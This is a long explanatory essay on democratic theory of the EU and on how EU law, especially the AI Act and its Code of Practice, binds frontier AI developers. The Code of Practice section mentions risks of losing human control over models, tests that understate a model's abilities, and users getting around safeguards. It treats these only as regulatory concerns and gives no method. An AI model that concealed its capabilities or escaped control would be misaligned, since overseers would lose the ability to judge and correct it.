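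For much of the twentieth century, state, society and economy had roughly the same borders, at least in Europe. Global markets have changed this, and Habermas observes in *The European Nation-State and the Pressures of Globalization* that states are now "embedded within markets" rather than containing their national economies. Governments have tried to recover some control through international organisations, but he thinks this weakens democracy further, because officials then settle abroad what parliaments used to debate. In his view, electing the governments that send these officials does not make up for the loss.

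Habermas concludes that democratic procedures have to extend beyond the nation-state. Lupel (2004) describes his proposal in *The Postnational Constellation* as a regrouping of political authority above the national level but below the global one, with the EU as the leading case. In *Why Europe Needs a Constitution* (2001), Habermas presents the EU as an attempt by governments to recover in Brussels some of the power to intervene that they have lost at home. In his view, a European constitution would increase the members' capacity to act together but would not determine how they used it, so those who want stricter control of markets would still have to win elections.

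Habermas grants that the evidence that governments have lost control is mixed. Governments under pressure to cut taxes on capital still seem to have several options in employment and welfare policy. The evidence from studies of regulatory competition is also mixed, since company tax rates fell but environmental rules generally did not weaken. His case for a larger polity is therefore more convincing for tax than for standards that a state can enforce at its own border.

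### Citizens with two roles

Habermas argues that a state can give up some of its sovereignty to a supranational union without making its citizens any less self-governing, provided that they help to make the union's law on equal terms with the citizens of the other states. He is answering a common objection to supranational democracy, which holds that sovereignty cannot be divided and that either the nation or the union must have the last word. In his view, the objection confuses a state's freedom from any higher authority with a people's freedom to live under laws it has made.

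He finds two innovations in the EU that make such an arrangement possible. European law takes precedence over national law, although the union has no army or police to compel its members. The states keep the means of force and use them to enforce European law. National courts may still refuse to let European law damage the democratic core of their own constitutions, and he thinks they are right to do so.

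The other innovation concerns who founded the union. Habermas thinks its authority comes from the same individuals acting in two roles, as citizens of the union and as members of a national people. When a Dutch voter helps elect the European Parliament, she should consider what is good for Europeans in general. When she helps elect the Dutch government, which sits in the Council, she may reasonably put Dutch interests first. Neither role outranks the other, so a law has full democratic support only when people can accept it in both roles, and Parliament and the Council should have equal weight.

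The EU falls short of this standard. Habermas has called for the Parliament to gain the right to propose laws, and for laws in every field of policy to require the approval of both chambers. He also wants the Commission to answer equally to both. The EU would still not be a federal state, because its members would keep a much stronger position than Bavaria has in Germany or Ohio has in the United States.

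The account of two roles is partly a reconstruction. Habermas recommends reading the EU's history as if a properly composed convention had intended the outcome, though he acknowledges that political elites built the union by treaty. Walker (2019), in *Habermas's European constitution*, distinguishes this reconstructive use of a constitution from Habermas's earlier hope that a constitution would act as a catalyst and his later interest in refounding the union. The reconstruction shows that shared sovereignty is coherent, but it can't show that voters think of themselves in this way or would accept a painful law because of it.

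### Whether Europe has a public

Dieter Grimm, then a judge on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, argued in *Does Europe Need a Constitution?* (1995) that the EU lacked the shared public debate that a democracy needs in addition to elections. Citizens have to form opinions together between votes, through newspapers, parties, unions and associations. In Europe these were almost entirely national, and most people could not follow a debate in another member's language. He thought giving the European Parliament more power would make matters worse, because it would weaken national parliaments, which had such a public, in favour of one that did not. His argument rests on communication and does not require a people to share ancestry.

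Habermas answered that national publics did not exist before the nation-state either. Schools, conscription, mass newspapers and election campaigns produced them, and people who had thought of themselves as subjects of a prince or natives of a valley learned to feel obligations towards millions of strangers. He saw no reason why this process must stop at national borders. Even without a common newspaper or language, it would be enough for national media to report the same controversies at the same time and carry each other's arguments in translation, as they already did for a few days around meetings of European leaders.

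Both men therefore accepted that democracy needs a public, but disagreed about which comes first. *European Constitutionalism* (2021) describes the problem as circular, because a constitution and a people each require the other. Habermas hoped to break the circle with a referendum on a European constitution, since the campaign would create a debate across the continent. *The paradox of ‘the people’* reports that he also expected the constitution to make a shared political culture possible without threatening national ones.

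Governments tried something like this soon afterwards. They signed a constitutional treaty in 2004, and in 2005 French voters rejected it by 55% to 45% and Dutch voters by 62% to 38%. The French campaign was lively, but it was largely about French concerns. The theory called for a single vote of all Europeans, which was not held, so the treaty's failure is not a fair test of it. The failure does support Grimm's more modest claim that a text cannot quickly create a public. Turnout in European elections is similar evidence. It fell from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014, then recovered to about 51% in 2019 and 2024.

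### Whether integration governs markets or frees them

The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck accepts that markets have escaped democratic control, but thinks European integration helped them do so. In *Gekaufte Zeit* (2013), published in English as *Buying Time*, he treats Hayek's essay as a good description of what the EU became. A union with free movement of capital and too little solidarity for common social policy will dismantle national protection without replacing it. A common currency then prevents weaker economies from devaluing, so they have to cut wages and spending instead. Streeck's remedy was to defend and restore what remained of national institutions.

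Habermas, in *Democracy or capitalism?*, concedes much of this. During the euro crisis, governments imposed budget rules on each other without giving the European Parliament more power. He cites the Cannes summit, where other leaders forced the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, to abandon a planned referendum. He even says this trend will probably prevail. But he thinks returning powers to national governments is a nostalgic remedy, because the governments of the 1960s controlled markets that were still mostly national. If a government recovered its old powers today, investors could still move capital without its consent.

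Streeck used southern Italy and eastern Germany as a warning about common economic programmes, because decades of transfers had not closed their gap with richer regions. Habermas replied that both cases were unusual, since East Germany had to replace its whole economic system at once and corrupt local power structures had held back development in southern Italy. When Streeck cited separatism in Belgium and Spain, Habermas answered that such conflicts break out when economic insecurity drives people back to older identities, and are therefore partly a result of failed policy.

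Streeck also feared that a European majority would permanently outvote smaller nations and make their ways of life uniform. The reply is that Council votes already count both states and populations, and that small countries have more seats in the Parliament than their populations alone would give them. Malta has about one member for every 90,000 people, compared with about one for every 870,000 in Germany. Habermas adds that standards citizens adopt after a debate differ from those creditors impose, even if both make countries more alike.

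These answers establish that a union could govern markets democratically, which Streeck had doubted. They give less reason to think that it will, and Streeck has the better evidence on budgets and wages. His account fits the growth of environmental and consumer law less well, because the union adopted those rules, many of them against firms' opposition, in the same decades that it was removing barriers to capital.

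### Size, participation and Rodrik's trilemma

In *A Democratic Dilemma* (1994), the political scientist Robert Dahl described a trade-off that no constitutional design can remove entirely, between citizens' ability to influence their government and the government's ability to deal with what matters to them. People in a small country can take part more effectively, but some of their most serious problems begin outside its borders. A larger polity can deal with more of those problems, but each citizen has less influence over it.

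Habermas supports his case by quoting an earlier essay in which Dahl wrote that a large system would in many cases be more democratic than a small one, because it had more capacity to handle tasks such as defence or pollution. For Habermas, adding citizens makes politics more complex but not necessarily worse, as long as everyone can still take part and public discussion still works. That is true of the procedure, but a voter who was one of four million is now one of several hundred million, and organising a campaign to change a law has become much harder for her than for a company with an office in Brussels. A union can still be justified if the gain in control over pollution or capital is worth this loss of influence, and the answer will differ from one subject to another.

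In *The Globalization Paradox* (2011), the economist Dani Rodrik added a third term to the trade-off, arguing that a country can fully combine only two of deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics. If states integrate deeply and keep their sovereignty, they have to adopt the policies that investors want, whatever their voters think. Argentina tried this in the 1990s by tying its currency to the dollar, until protests brought down the government in 2001. If people want integration and democracy, they have to move democratic politics above the national level. To keep both sovereignty and democracy, states have to limit integration, as governments did after 1945 when they reduced tariffs but kept controls on capital.

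The trilemma provides a common basis for comparing the other theorists' positions. Habermas wants democracy at the supranational level, and Streeck wants to limit integration. Hayek accepts large restrictions on what voters can decide in exchange for peace and open borders. Rodrik doubted that democracy could work on a global scale and generally preferred thinner integration that left room for national differences.

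However, the three terms of the trilemma are matters of degree, and the argument is much weaker between the extremes. Norway and Canada are open economies with vigorous democracies, and both keep many rules that investors dislike. The trade-off is most severe for mobile capital and mild for standards that apply to goods at the border. A union that resolves the trilemma among its members also still faces it in the larger world market, even though Europeans, for example, may decide on a rule democratically and at the right scale for Europe.

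### Regulation without a full polity

All these arguments assume that a union needs much the same kind of democratic support as a state. The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone disputed this in *Regulating Europe* (1996) and later essays. He argued that only elected majorities should decide policies that take from some people and give to others. But policies that correct a market failure can leave nearly everyone better off, and he thought governments could hand these to independent experts, just as most democracies hand interest rates to a central bank, provided that the experts have a narrow task, give reasons for their decisions and answer to the courts.

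Delegation also solves a problem of commitment. A government may sincerely promise a strict rule and then drop it before an election or when a large employer complains. If an independent body enforces the rule, firms and neighbouring states have more reason to believe it will last. Majone thought a major reason member states gave regulatory powers to the Commission was that they did not trust each other to enforce common rules at home.

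Two episodes support his view. The euro countries had agreed to limit their budget deficits, but let their own finance ministers decide whether to act against offenders. In November 2003 the ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany. The Commission, however, controls mergers, and in February 2019 it blocked one between the train makers Siemens and Alstom that the French and German governments had openly supported. Two cases don't prove a rule, and a government can accept a blocked merger far more easily than a budget cut. Still, in these cases France and Germany got their way only when governments had kept the decision for themselves instead of delegating it.

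The American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik defended the EU on somewhat different grounds in *In Defence of the "Democratic Deficit"* (2002), arguing that it was adequate because it did not try to be a state. The EU has narrow powers and a small budget and staff, and its laws need the support of elected governments as well as an elected Parliament. The tasks it handles most independently, such as central banking and competition policy, are ones that national democracies also keep away from daily politics. Few voters care much about technical standards, so low interest in European elections does not show that the system is illegitimate.

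Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied to both in 2006 that hardly any regulation leaves everyone better off. A safety standard may favour large firms over small ones, or consumers over workers. Where parties do not compete over a policy, voters never learn what the alternatives were, so nobody can say that the policy is what voters would have wanted. Habermas likewise rejects proposals that substitute transparency, good reasons or judicial control for democratic participation, because each supplies only part of what makes a law legitimate.

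Majone's distinction is still useful if one treats it as a matter of degree. A ban on a poisonous paint hurts a few producers, who can change their product. Shutting down an industry that a whole region depends on is closer to redistribution, whatever the legal basis, and an expert agency will struggle to justify it on its own authority.

### When a union can hold a strict rule

The economic theories are about what a union should do, and the political ones are mostly about what its citizens or governments will accept. But each implies a condition under which a strict common rule should survive pressure.

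| Theory | The rule should last when | The rule should weaken when |
|---|---|---|
| Oates, Olson, Alesina and Spolaore | effects on neighbours are large compared with members' disagreements | enlargement or economic divergence increases the disagreements |
| Hayek | it applies generally and asks no region to support another | one country's industry bears most of the cost |
| Scharpf | it governs products, and its opponents cannot assemble enough votes for repeal | it governs production, and poorer members cannot afford it |
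| Habermas | citizens debated it and regard it as their own law | governments settled it among themselves |
| Streeck | owners of capital lose little from it | investors can credibly threaten to leave |
| Rodrik | the union is willing to limit access to its market | the union puts openness to the world economy first |
| Majone | an independent body enforces it and most people gain | the losers are many or concentrated, or governments take enforcement back |
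| Moravcsik | national governments still want it and few voters object | it becomes a leading issue in national elections |

A product safety rule with large cross-border effects and an independent enforcer meets nearly all of these conditions, which may be why the EU has so many such rules. Most of the theories also predict that a union will struggle with a rule on production if it places heavy costs on one large member and the industry can move elsewhere. In the worked example, the state that lost 19 needed compensation, and a union with a budget of 1% of income has little to offer it.

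The sharpest disagreement is over public attention. If Moravcsik is right, strict rules are safest when experts apply them quietly and voters pay little attention. But the rules are then vulnerable if a firm or government turns their cost into a national grievance, because few people will have heard the case for them. Habermas would accept a slower and more contentious process at the start, in which some strict proposals would fail, to get rules that the public is prepared to defend. Majone would design an enforcer that should be able to withstand temporary political hostility without needing to be popular. This independence depends on the law that created the enforcer and on how hard it is for member states to change that law.

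## How European Union law binds states and developers, and what other blocs lack

The EU can make law only where its member states have given it the power by treaty. No treaty article mentions AI, so the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between members. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 on the same legal basis.

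### A power over the market

Article 114 allows the EU to pursue safety, but only through rules that help the market work. In 1998 the EU used the article's predecessor to ban nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany, which had voted against the ban, challenged it, and the Court of Justice annulled it in the *Tobacco Advertising* judgment of October 2000. The Court accepted that conflicting national rules on advertisements could stop a magazine from crossing a border, but found that banning posters, or branded parasols and ashtrays in hotels, did not make those items easier to trade. It held that differences between national laws are not enough to justify an EU measure, which must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. In 2003 the EU passed a narrower ban covering print, radio and the internet, and Germany's challenge failed.

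The AI Act should pass this test fairly easily, because 27 national testing regimes would make it hard to sell one model across the union. A ban on large training runs, even for models nobody sells, would probably be easier to challenge. Article 114 also excludes taxes, so the EU could not use it to tax computing power.

Once the Commission has proposed a law under Article 114, the law needs a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population but can't block a law without a fourth government.

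The same procedure can loosen a rule. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and that it entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the main duties on model providers. Scharpf's joint-decision trap therefore protects a strict rule only modestly where governments vote by majority and most of them want a change.

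EU law also limits governments that want to be stricter than their neighbours. After harmonisation under Article 114, a state needs the Commission's approval to keep a stricter national rule. To introduce a new one, it needs new scientific evidence of a problem specific to its territory. With some exceptions, such as laws that protect workers from their employers' use of AI, the Act is closer to a single common rule than to a minimum that states may exceed.

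### How a regulation reaches a company

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A directive, the EU's other main kind of law, sets a goal and leaves each national parliament to pass a law that achieves it.

European law can apply to companies without a national law in between, a principle that goes back to a customs dispute. In 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany and had to pay a duty of 8%, up from 3%. The founding treaty forbade members to raise duties on each other's goods, but the Dutch government argued that a private company could not rely on the treaty in a Dutch court. In 1963 the Court of Justice held that it could, because the treaty gave rights to individuals as well as imposing obligations on states. Direct effect, as this is known, allows companies to enforce European law in their national courts.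 A regulation can also impose duties on them directly.

National judges must set aside any national law that conflicts with European law. Without this principle, called primacy, a parliament could cancel direct effect by passing a contrary law. The principle comes from a dispute brought by Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer with shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised. He refused to pay a bill and argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty. Italy's Constitutional Court held in early 1964 that the newer Italian law prevailed. A few months later, in *Costa v ENEL*, the Court of Justice held the opposite, reasoning that the treaty could not mean different things in different states depending on later national laws.

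National courts accept primacy only within limits. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow a judgment of the Court of Justice on bond purchases by the European Central Bank. The Commission started proceedings against Germany and dropped them in 2021, after the government formally affirmed the primacy of European law. Such refusals are rare, and a product rule is unlikely to cause one.

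A developer in Paris therefore has to meet the AI Act's duties even if a French statute exempts it. It also can't look for a lenient national regulator, because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, as the European Parliament and Council confirm. The AI Office does this work within the Commission, but the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission itself, which can now investigate and fine providers.

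### What the member states kept

The EU treaties leave national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act therefore excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the full amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work.

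Because of the word "exclusively", a developer can't take a commercial model outside the Act by also selling it to an army. A government can't exempt a company just by invoking security, either. In a 2020 case brought by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice held that EU law applied when states made telecom companies keep customers' data for the security services.

Governments can also still compete for data centres through taxes, energy supply and building permits, which remain largely national.

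### Who has to comply

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, wherever it is based. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement will follow them.

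Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the consolidated law, gives the test in Article 51. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a cluster of 10,000 passes the threshold in

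10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The Commission can adjust the threshold as chips and training methods improve, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. In the same notification, it may contest the presumption by arguing that, despite meeting the threshold, its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk.

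Training computation is an imperfect measure of danger, since a more efficient developer may reach the same capabilities with less. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users. The provider can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. It can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts.

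### The duties, from documentation to security

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists what every provider of a general-purpose model must do:

- keep technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
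- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify works whose owners have reserved their rights;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of open-source models with public weights do not have to draw up technical documentation or supply information to other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 54, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate before placing a model on the market there. The AI Office can then deal with the representative as well as the provider, or instead of the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the law must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office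 why. This gives the regulator a contact within its territory and possibly an early warning, but the representative may have few assets to pay a fine.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Articles 51, 52, 53 and 55 have the same wording in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 as in the 2024 law.

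### What the Code of Practice requires of a developer

Article 55 doesn't specify how thorough a test must be or how much risk is too much. A Code of Practice written by independent experts supplies some of the detail. Its chapter for the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), contains ten commitments.

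A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, it must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or critical infrastructure. It writes scenarios for how each harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity.

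The developer then divides each of the four main risks into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present abilities, so that the developer decides in advance what a more dangerous model would require. For cyberattacks, it might place a model in tier 1 if it can exploit known flaws in outdated software, and in tier 2 if it can break into a well-defended network without help. In its framework, the developer would describe the safeguards for tier 2, such as allowing access only to vetted users, and estimate when it will reach that tier. The developer must leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.

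If the risk is not acceptable under these criteria, the developer may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and reassessed it. However, the developer chooses the criteria and only has to justify them. The Code sets no maximum acceptable probability of, for instance, a biological attack, so two developers could follow it while accepting quite different risks.

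AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* highlights the requirement that independent external evaluators test the model alongside the developer's staff. The Code allows exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already found safe. Developers' security must protect at least against insiders and a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. A major state's intelligence service can do far more, and the Code lets developers decide which other attackers to expect.

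By the day it releases a model, the developer must send the AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead, the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days after release, as long as it sends an interim report first. The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to read or approve the report, so this isn't a licensing system.

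Developers must also report serious incidents, even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused the harm. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
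| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code is more specific here than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

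### Voluntary code, compulsory duties

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. A developer that doesn't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, still has all the duties in Article 55. It must either follow a European standard, once one exists, or show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets those duties. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can still be in breach of the Act.

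CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories gain a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. It also says the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice. That claim is more convincing for the reports to a regulator than for the risk tiers, which several developers had already adopted in their own policies. But a company can rewrite its own policy at any time, whereas a signatory that weakens its framework must send the new version to the AI Office and explain the changes.

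### What other blocs have and lack

Several blocs have some of the EU's legal features, but none of the four in the table also has a market of comparable size. Economic output figures are rounded estimates for 2024.

| Bloc | How it makes binding rules | Court | Enforcer against firms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Majority vote; regulations bind firms directly | Hears states, firms and the Commission | Commission, for AI models | $19 trillion |
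| ASEAN | Agreements by consensus | None; panels for disputes between states | National authorities | $4 trillion |
| African Union | Mainly treaties that each state ratifies | Human rights court with limited access | National authorities | $3 trillion |
| Mercosur | Consensus, then adoption into national law | Tribunal, mainly for disputes between states | National authorities | $3 trillion |
| Eurasian Economic Union | Decisions of its commission apply directly | Hears states and firms | Mostly national authorities | $2.5 trillion |

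None of these four blocs appears to have adopted a binding AI rule. ASEAN published a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. ASEAN lacks majority voting, so the member most worried about losing investment can limit how strict any shared rule is. Individual members can go further, as Vietnam did when it passed its own AI law in December 2025.

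The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in 2024, which guides governments but places no duties on companies. The union has no working legislature, since the Pan-African Parliament can only advise. Its treaties are also slow to become binding. The convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, came into force only in 2023, when a fifteenth state ratified it.

Mercosur has produced declarations on AI but no rules. Its main weakness is that its measures lack direct effect. After its governments agree on a measure, each has to bring it into national law, and the measure generally takes effect only when all have done so. Any government can therefore delay a rule it has already accepted.

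The Eurasian Economic Union (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan) is the closest to the EU in legal design. Its technical regulations on products such as toys and lifts already apply directly in all five states, and it could in principle regulate AI products in the same way. But a member that dislikes a decision can refer it to a higher body that decides by consensus. Russia also produces more than four-fifths of the union's output, so the union's institutions have little independence from Russia.

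Direct effect is of limited use without a large market. In the Andean Community, common decisions apply directly in Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, and a court in Quito interprets them. But the four economies together are about a twentieth the size of the EU's, so a frontier developer would lose little by staying away.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. It negotiated the text over two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public bodies and private companies that act for them,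 according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. For other companies, governments must address the risks but can choose how. The treaty sets no computing threshold and prescribes no tests for particular models.

The convention was not in force in September 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and that only the EU had ratified it. Since the EU is not a Council member, three Council members and one other party must still ratify. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed, but signing only obliges them not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of binding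 law but for now mainly lets governments show their support for regulation.

Once in force, the convention would create a Conference of the Parties to interpret it and monitor how governments apply it, but this body could not act as a court or impose sanctions. The Council of Europe's court, the European Court of Human Rights, may well hear cases about AI, but it applies a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments bind only states. A person harmed by an AI model could complain to the court that a government had failed to protect them, but could not sue the developer there.

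## Whether the rules reach training, testing and internal use

The AI Act can govern a training run in Texas only if the developer sells the finished model in Europe. Article 2(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The developer may have no legal connection with the EU during training, but once it offers the model to customers there, it has to account to the Commission for how it tested and secured the model, including the work its staff did in Texas.

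Article 2(1) reaches further for AI systems, the applications that companies build around models. It covers a company that puts a system into service in the EU, an organisation in the EU that uses one, and a foreign company whose system produces output that people use in the EU. But the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk fall on providers of models, and the Act attaches few duties to most systems, such as coding assistants. So even if the Act covers a developer's internal system, the developer may not have to test the model inside it for dangerous abilities.

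### Duties that look back to training

The Act's copyright duty shows how a condition of sale can extend to training abroad. Copyright law is territorial, so a developer that copies books onto a server in Virginia answers to American courts for the copying. Article 53 nevertheless requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, applies this duty wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by training under looser rules elsewhere.

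A recital can help to interpret an article, but it can't create a duty by itself. An American provider could argue that a policy for complying with EU copyright law need not cover copying that this law never governed. Providers must have a policy, but it is unclear how that duty affects training in the United States.

The law firm Freshfields, citing recitals 114 and 115, explains that the duties to assess risks and protect models with systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, that lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that everything the same provider later develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. On the Commission's reading, a developer that left its weights unprotected during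 training can't defend itself by arguing that the model wasn't yet on sale.

### The exemption for work before release

Article 2(8) seems to contradict this, because it excludes from the Act any research, testing or development on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service.

The two rules are compatible if Article 2(8) only postpones the duties. The Commission would then have no power over tests while the model is unreleased, but after release the provider would be accountable for the model's whole lifecycle. A developer could argue that a testing exemption is worth little if it expires on the day of release, and that work done before then should stay exempt. No court has decided this. The notification rule supports the Commission's position, because its two-week deadline can begin before training ends, once the developer knows that the model will pass the computing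 threshold. The legislators evidently expected some duties to begin before release.

It is also unclear which activities the exemption covers. Pistillo (2026) observes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that it might include all work before release, from early experiments to the final safety training, or only some of it. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This definition fits a planned hospital trial better than an accident during a test.

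### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use a model themselves before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. California's law on frontier models expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but the AI Act has no such provision.

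Pistillo argues that the Act still covers much internal use, because a company rarely uses a bare model. To be useful, the model needs an interface, data and permission to run programs, which make it part of an AI system. Under Article 3, a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The model duties would therefore begin with the first internal use.

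This works reasonably well for a developer whose engineers use the system in Paris, but much less well for one whose engineers are all in California, outside the Union. Pistillo acknowledges that the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled. A developer abroad might still come under Article 2(1) by sending the system's research results to its European staff, but that rule concerns systems and would not obviously impose the duties that apply to models.

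Recital 97 also weakens the argument even for Paris, because under it the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exception, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote, suggests that the purpose of internal use matters, not only whether the model is part of a system.

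A broader reading would treat any use in the provider's own business as placing on the market. Pistillo doubts this reading because it would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The guidelines list internal processes among their examples of placing on the market, which seems to support the broader reading. But their fuller wording, given in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, limits the example to processes that are essential to what the company supplies to outsiders, or that have an effect on the rights of people in the EU.

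The opposite reading is that the Act does not cover internal models at all. Article 2(1) mentions putting into service only for systems, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo objects that the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones. This is a good reason to amend the law but a weaker reason to read it differently, since the legislators may have been thinking only about products.

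### Research as a model's only purpose

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer might claim this exemption for a model it uses only for AI research. Pistillo rejects this reading because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which loses its protection once the system is in service. Recital 109 is worded more loosely and would exempt people who merely use a model for scientific research, but a recital can't override an article.

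The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH is also more lenient towards scientific research, which it defines as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, AI research would be scientific if it is contained, fairly small and not aimed at better products. Training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour would qualify, but using a model to find ways to run the company's chips more efficiently would not.

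The analogy has problems, some of which Pistillo raises. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still scientific. The EU's data protection law sets no size limit on scientific research, and one of its recitals includes technological development and privately funded research. A company may also study a new learning method out of curiosity, then use it in its next commercial model two years later. Still, "sole purpose" is a demanding condition. A developer could perhaps meet it with a model trained for basic research, but hardly with a general-purpose AI model that the same staff use to write product code.

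### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four models, assuming that each passes the threshold for systemic risk unless stated otherwise.

| Model | Duties | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the US, sold in the EU | All model duties, including an EU representative | High, but lower for conduct during training |
| Trained and used only inside a US company | Probably none, unless staff in the EU use it or services there depend on it | High if all use is in the US and unconnected to EU services; otherwise low |
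| Unreleased successor of a model sold in the EU | Systemic-risk duties if it comes from the same pre-training run; otherwise perhaps only notification | Moderate for the same run, low for a new one |
| Open weights published abroad, downloaded in the EU | All model duties; without systemic risk, mainly a copyright policy and a training summary | High, unless the licence excludes the EU |

For the model sold in the EU, it is unclear whether the rules cover a fault that the developer fixed before release. Suppose thieves could easily have copied the weights in March, the developer fixed the problem in May, and European sales began in June. The lifecycle rule suggests a breach, while Article 2(8) suggests that the events of March were exempt.

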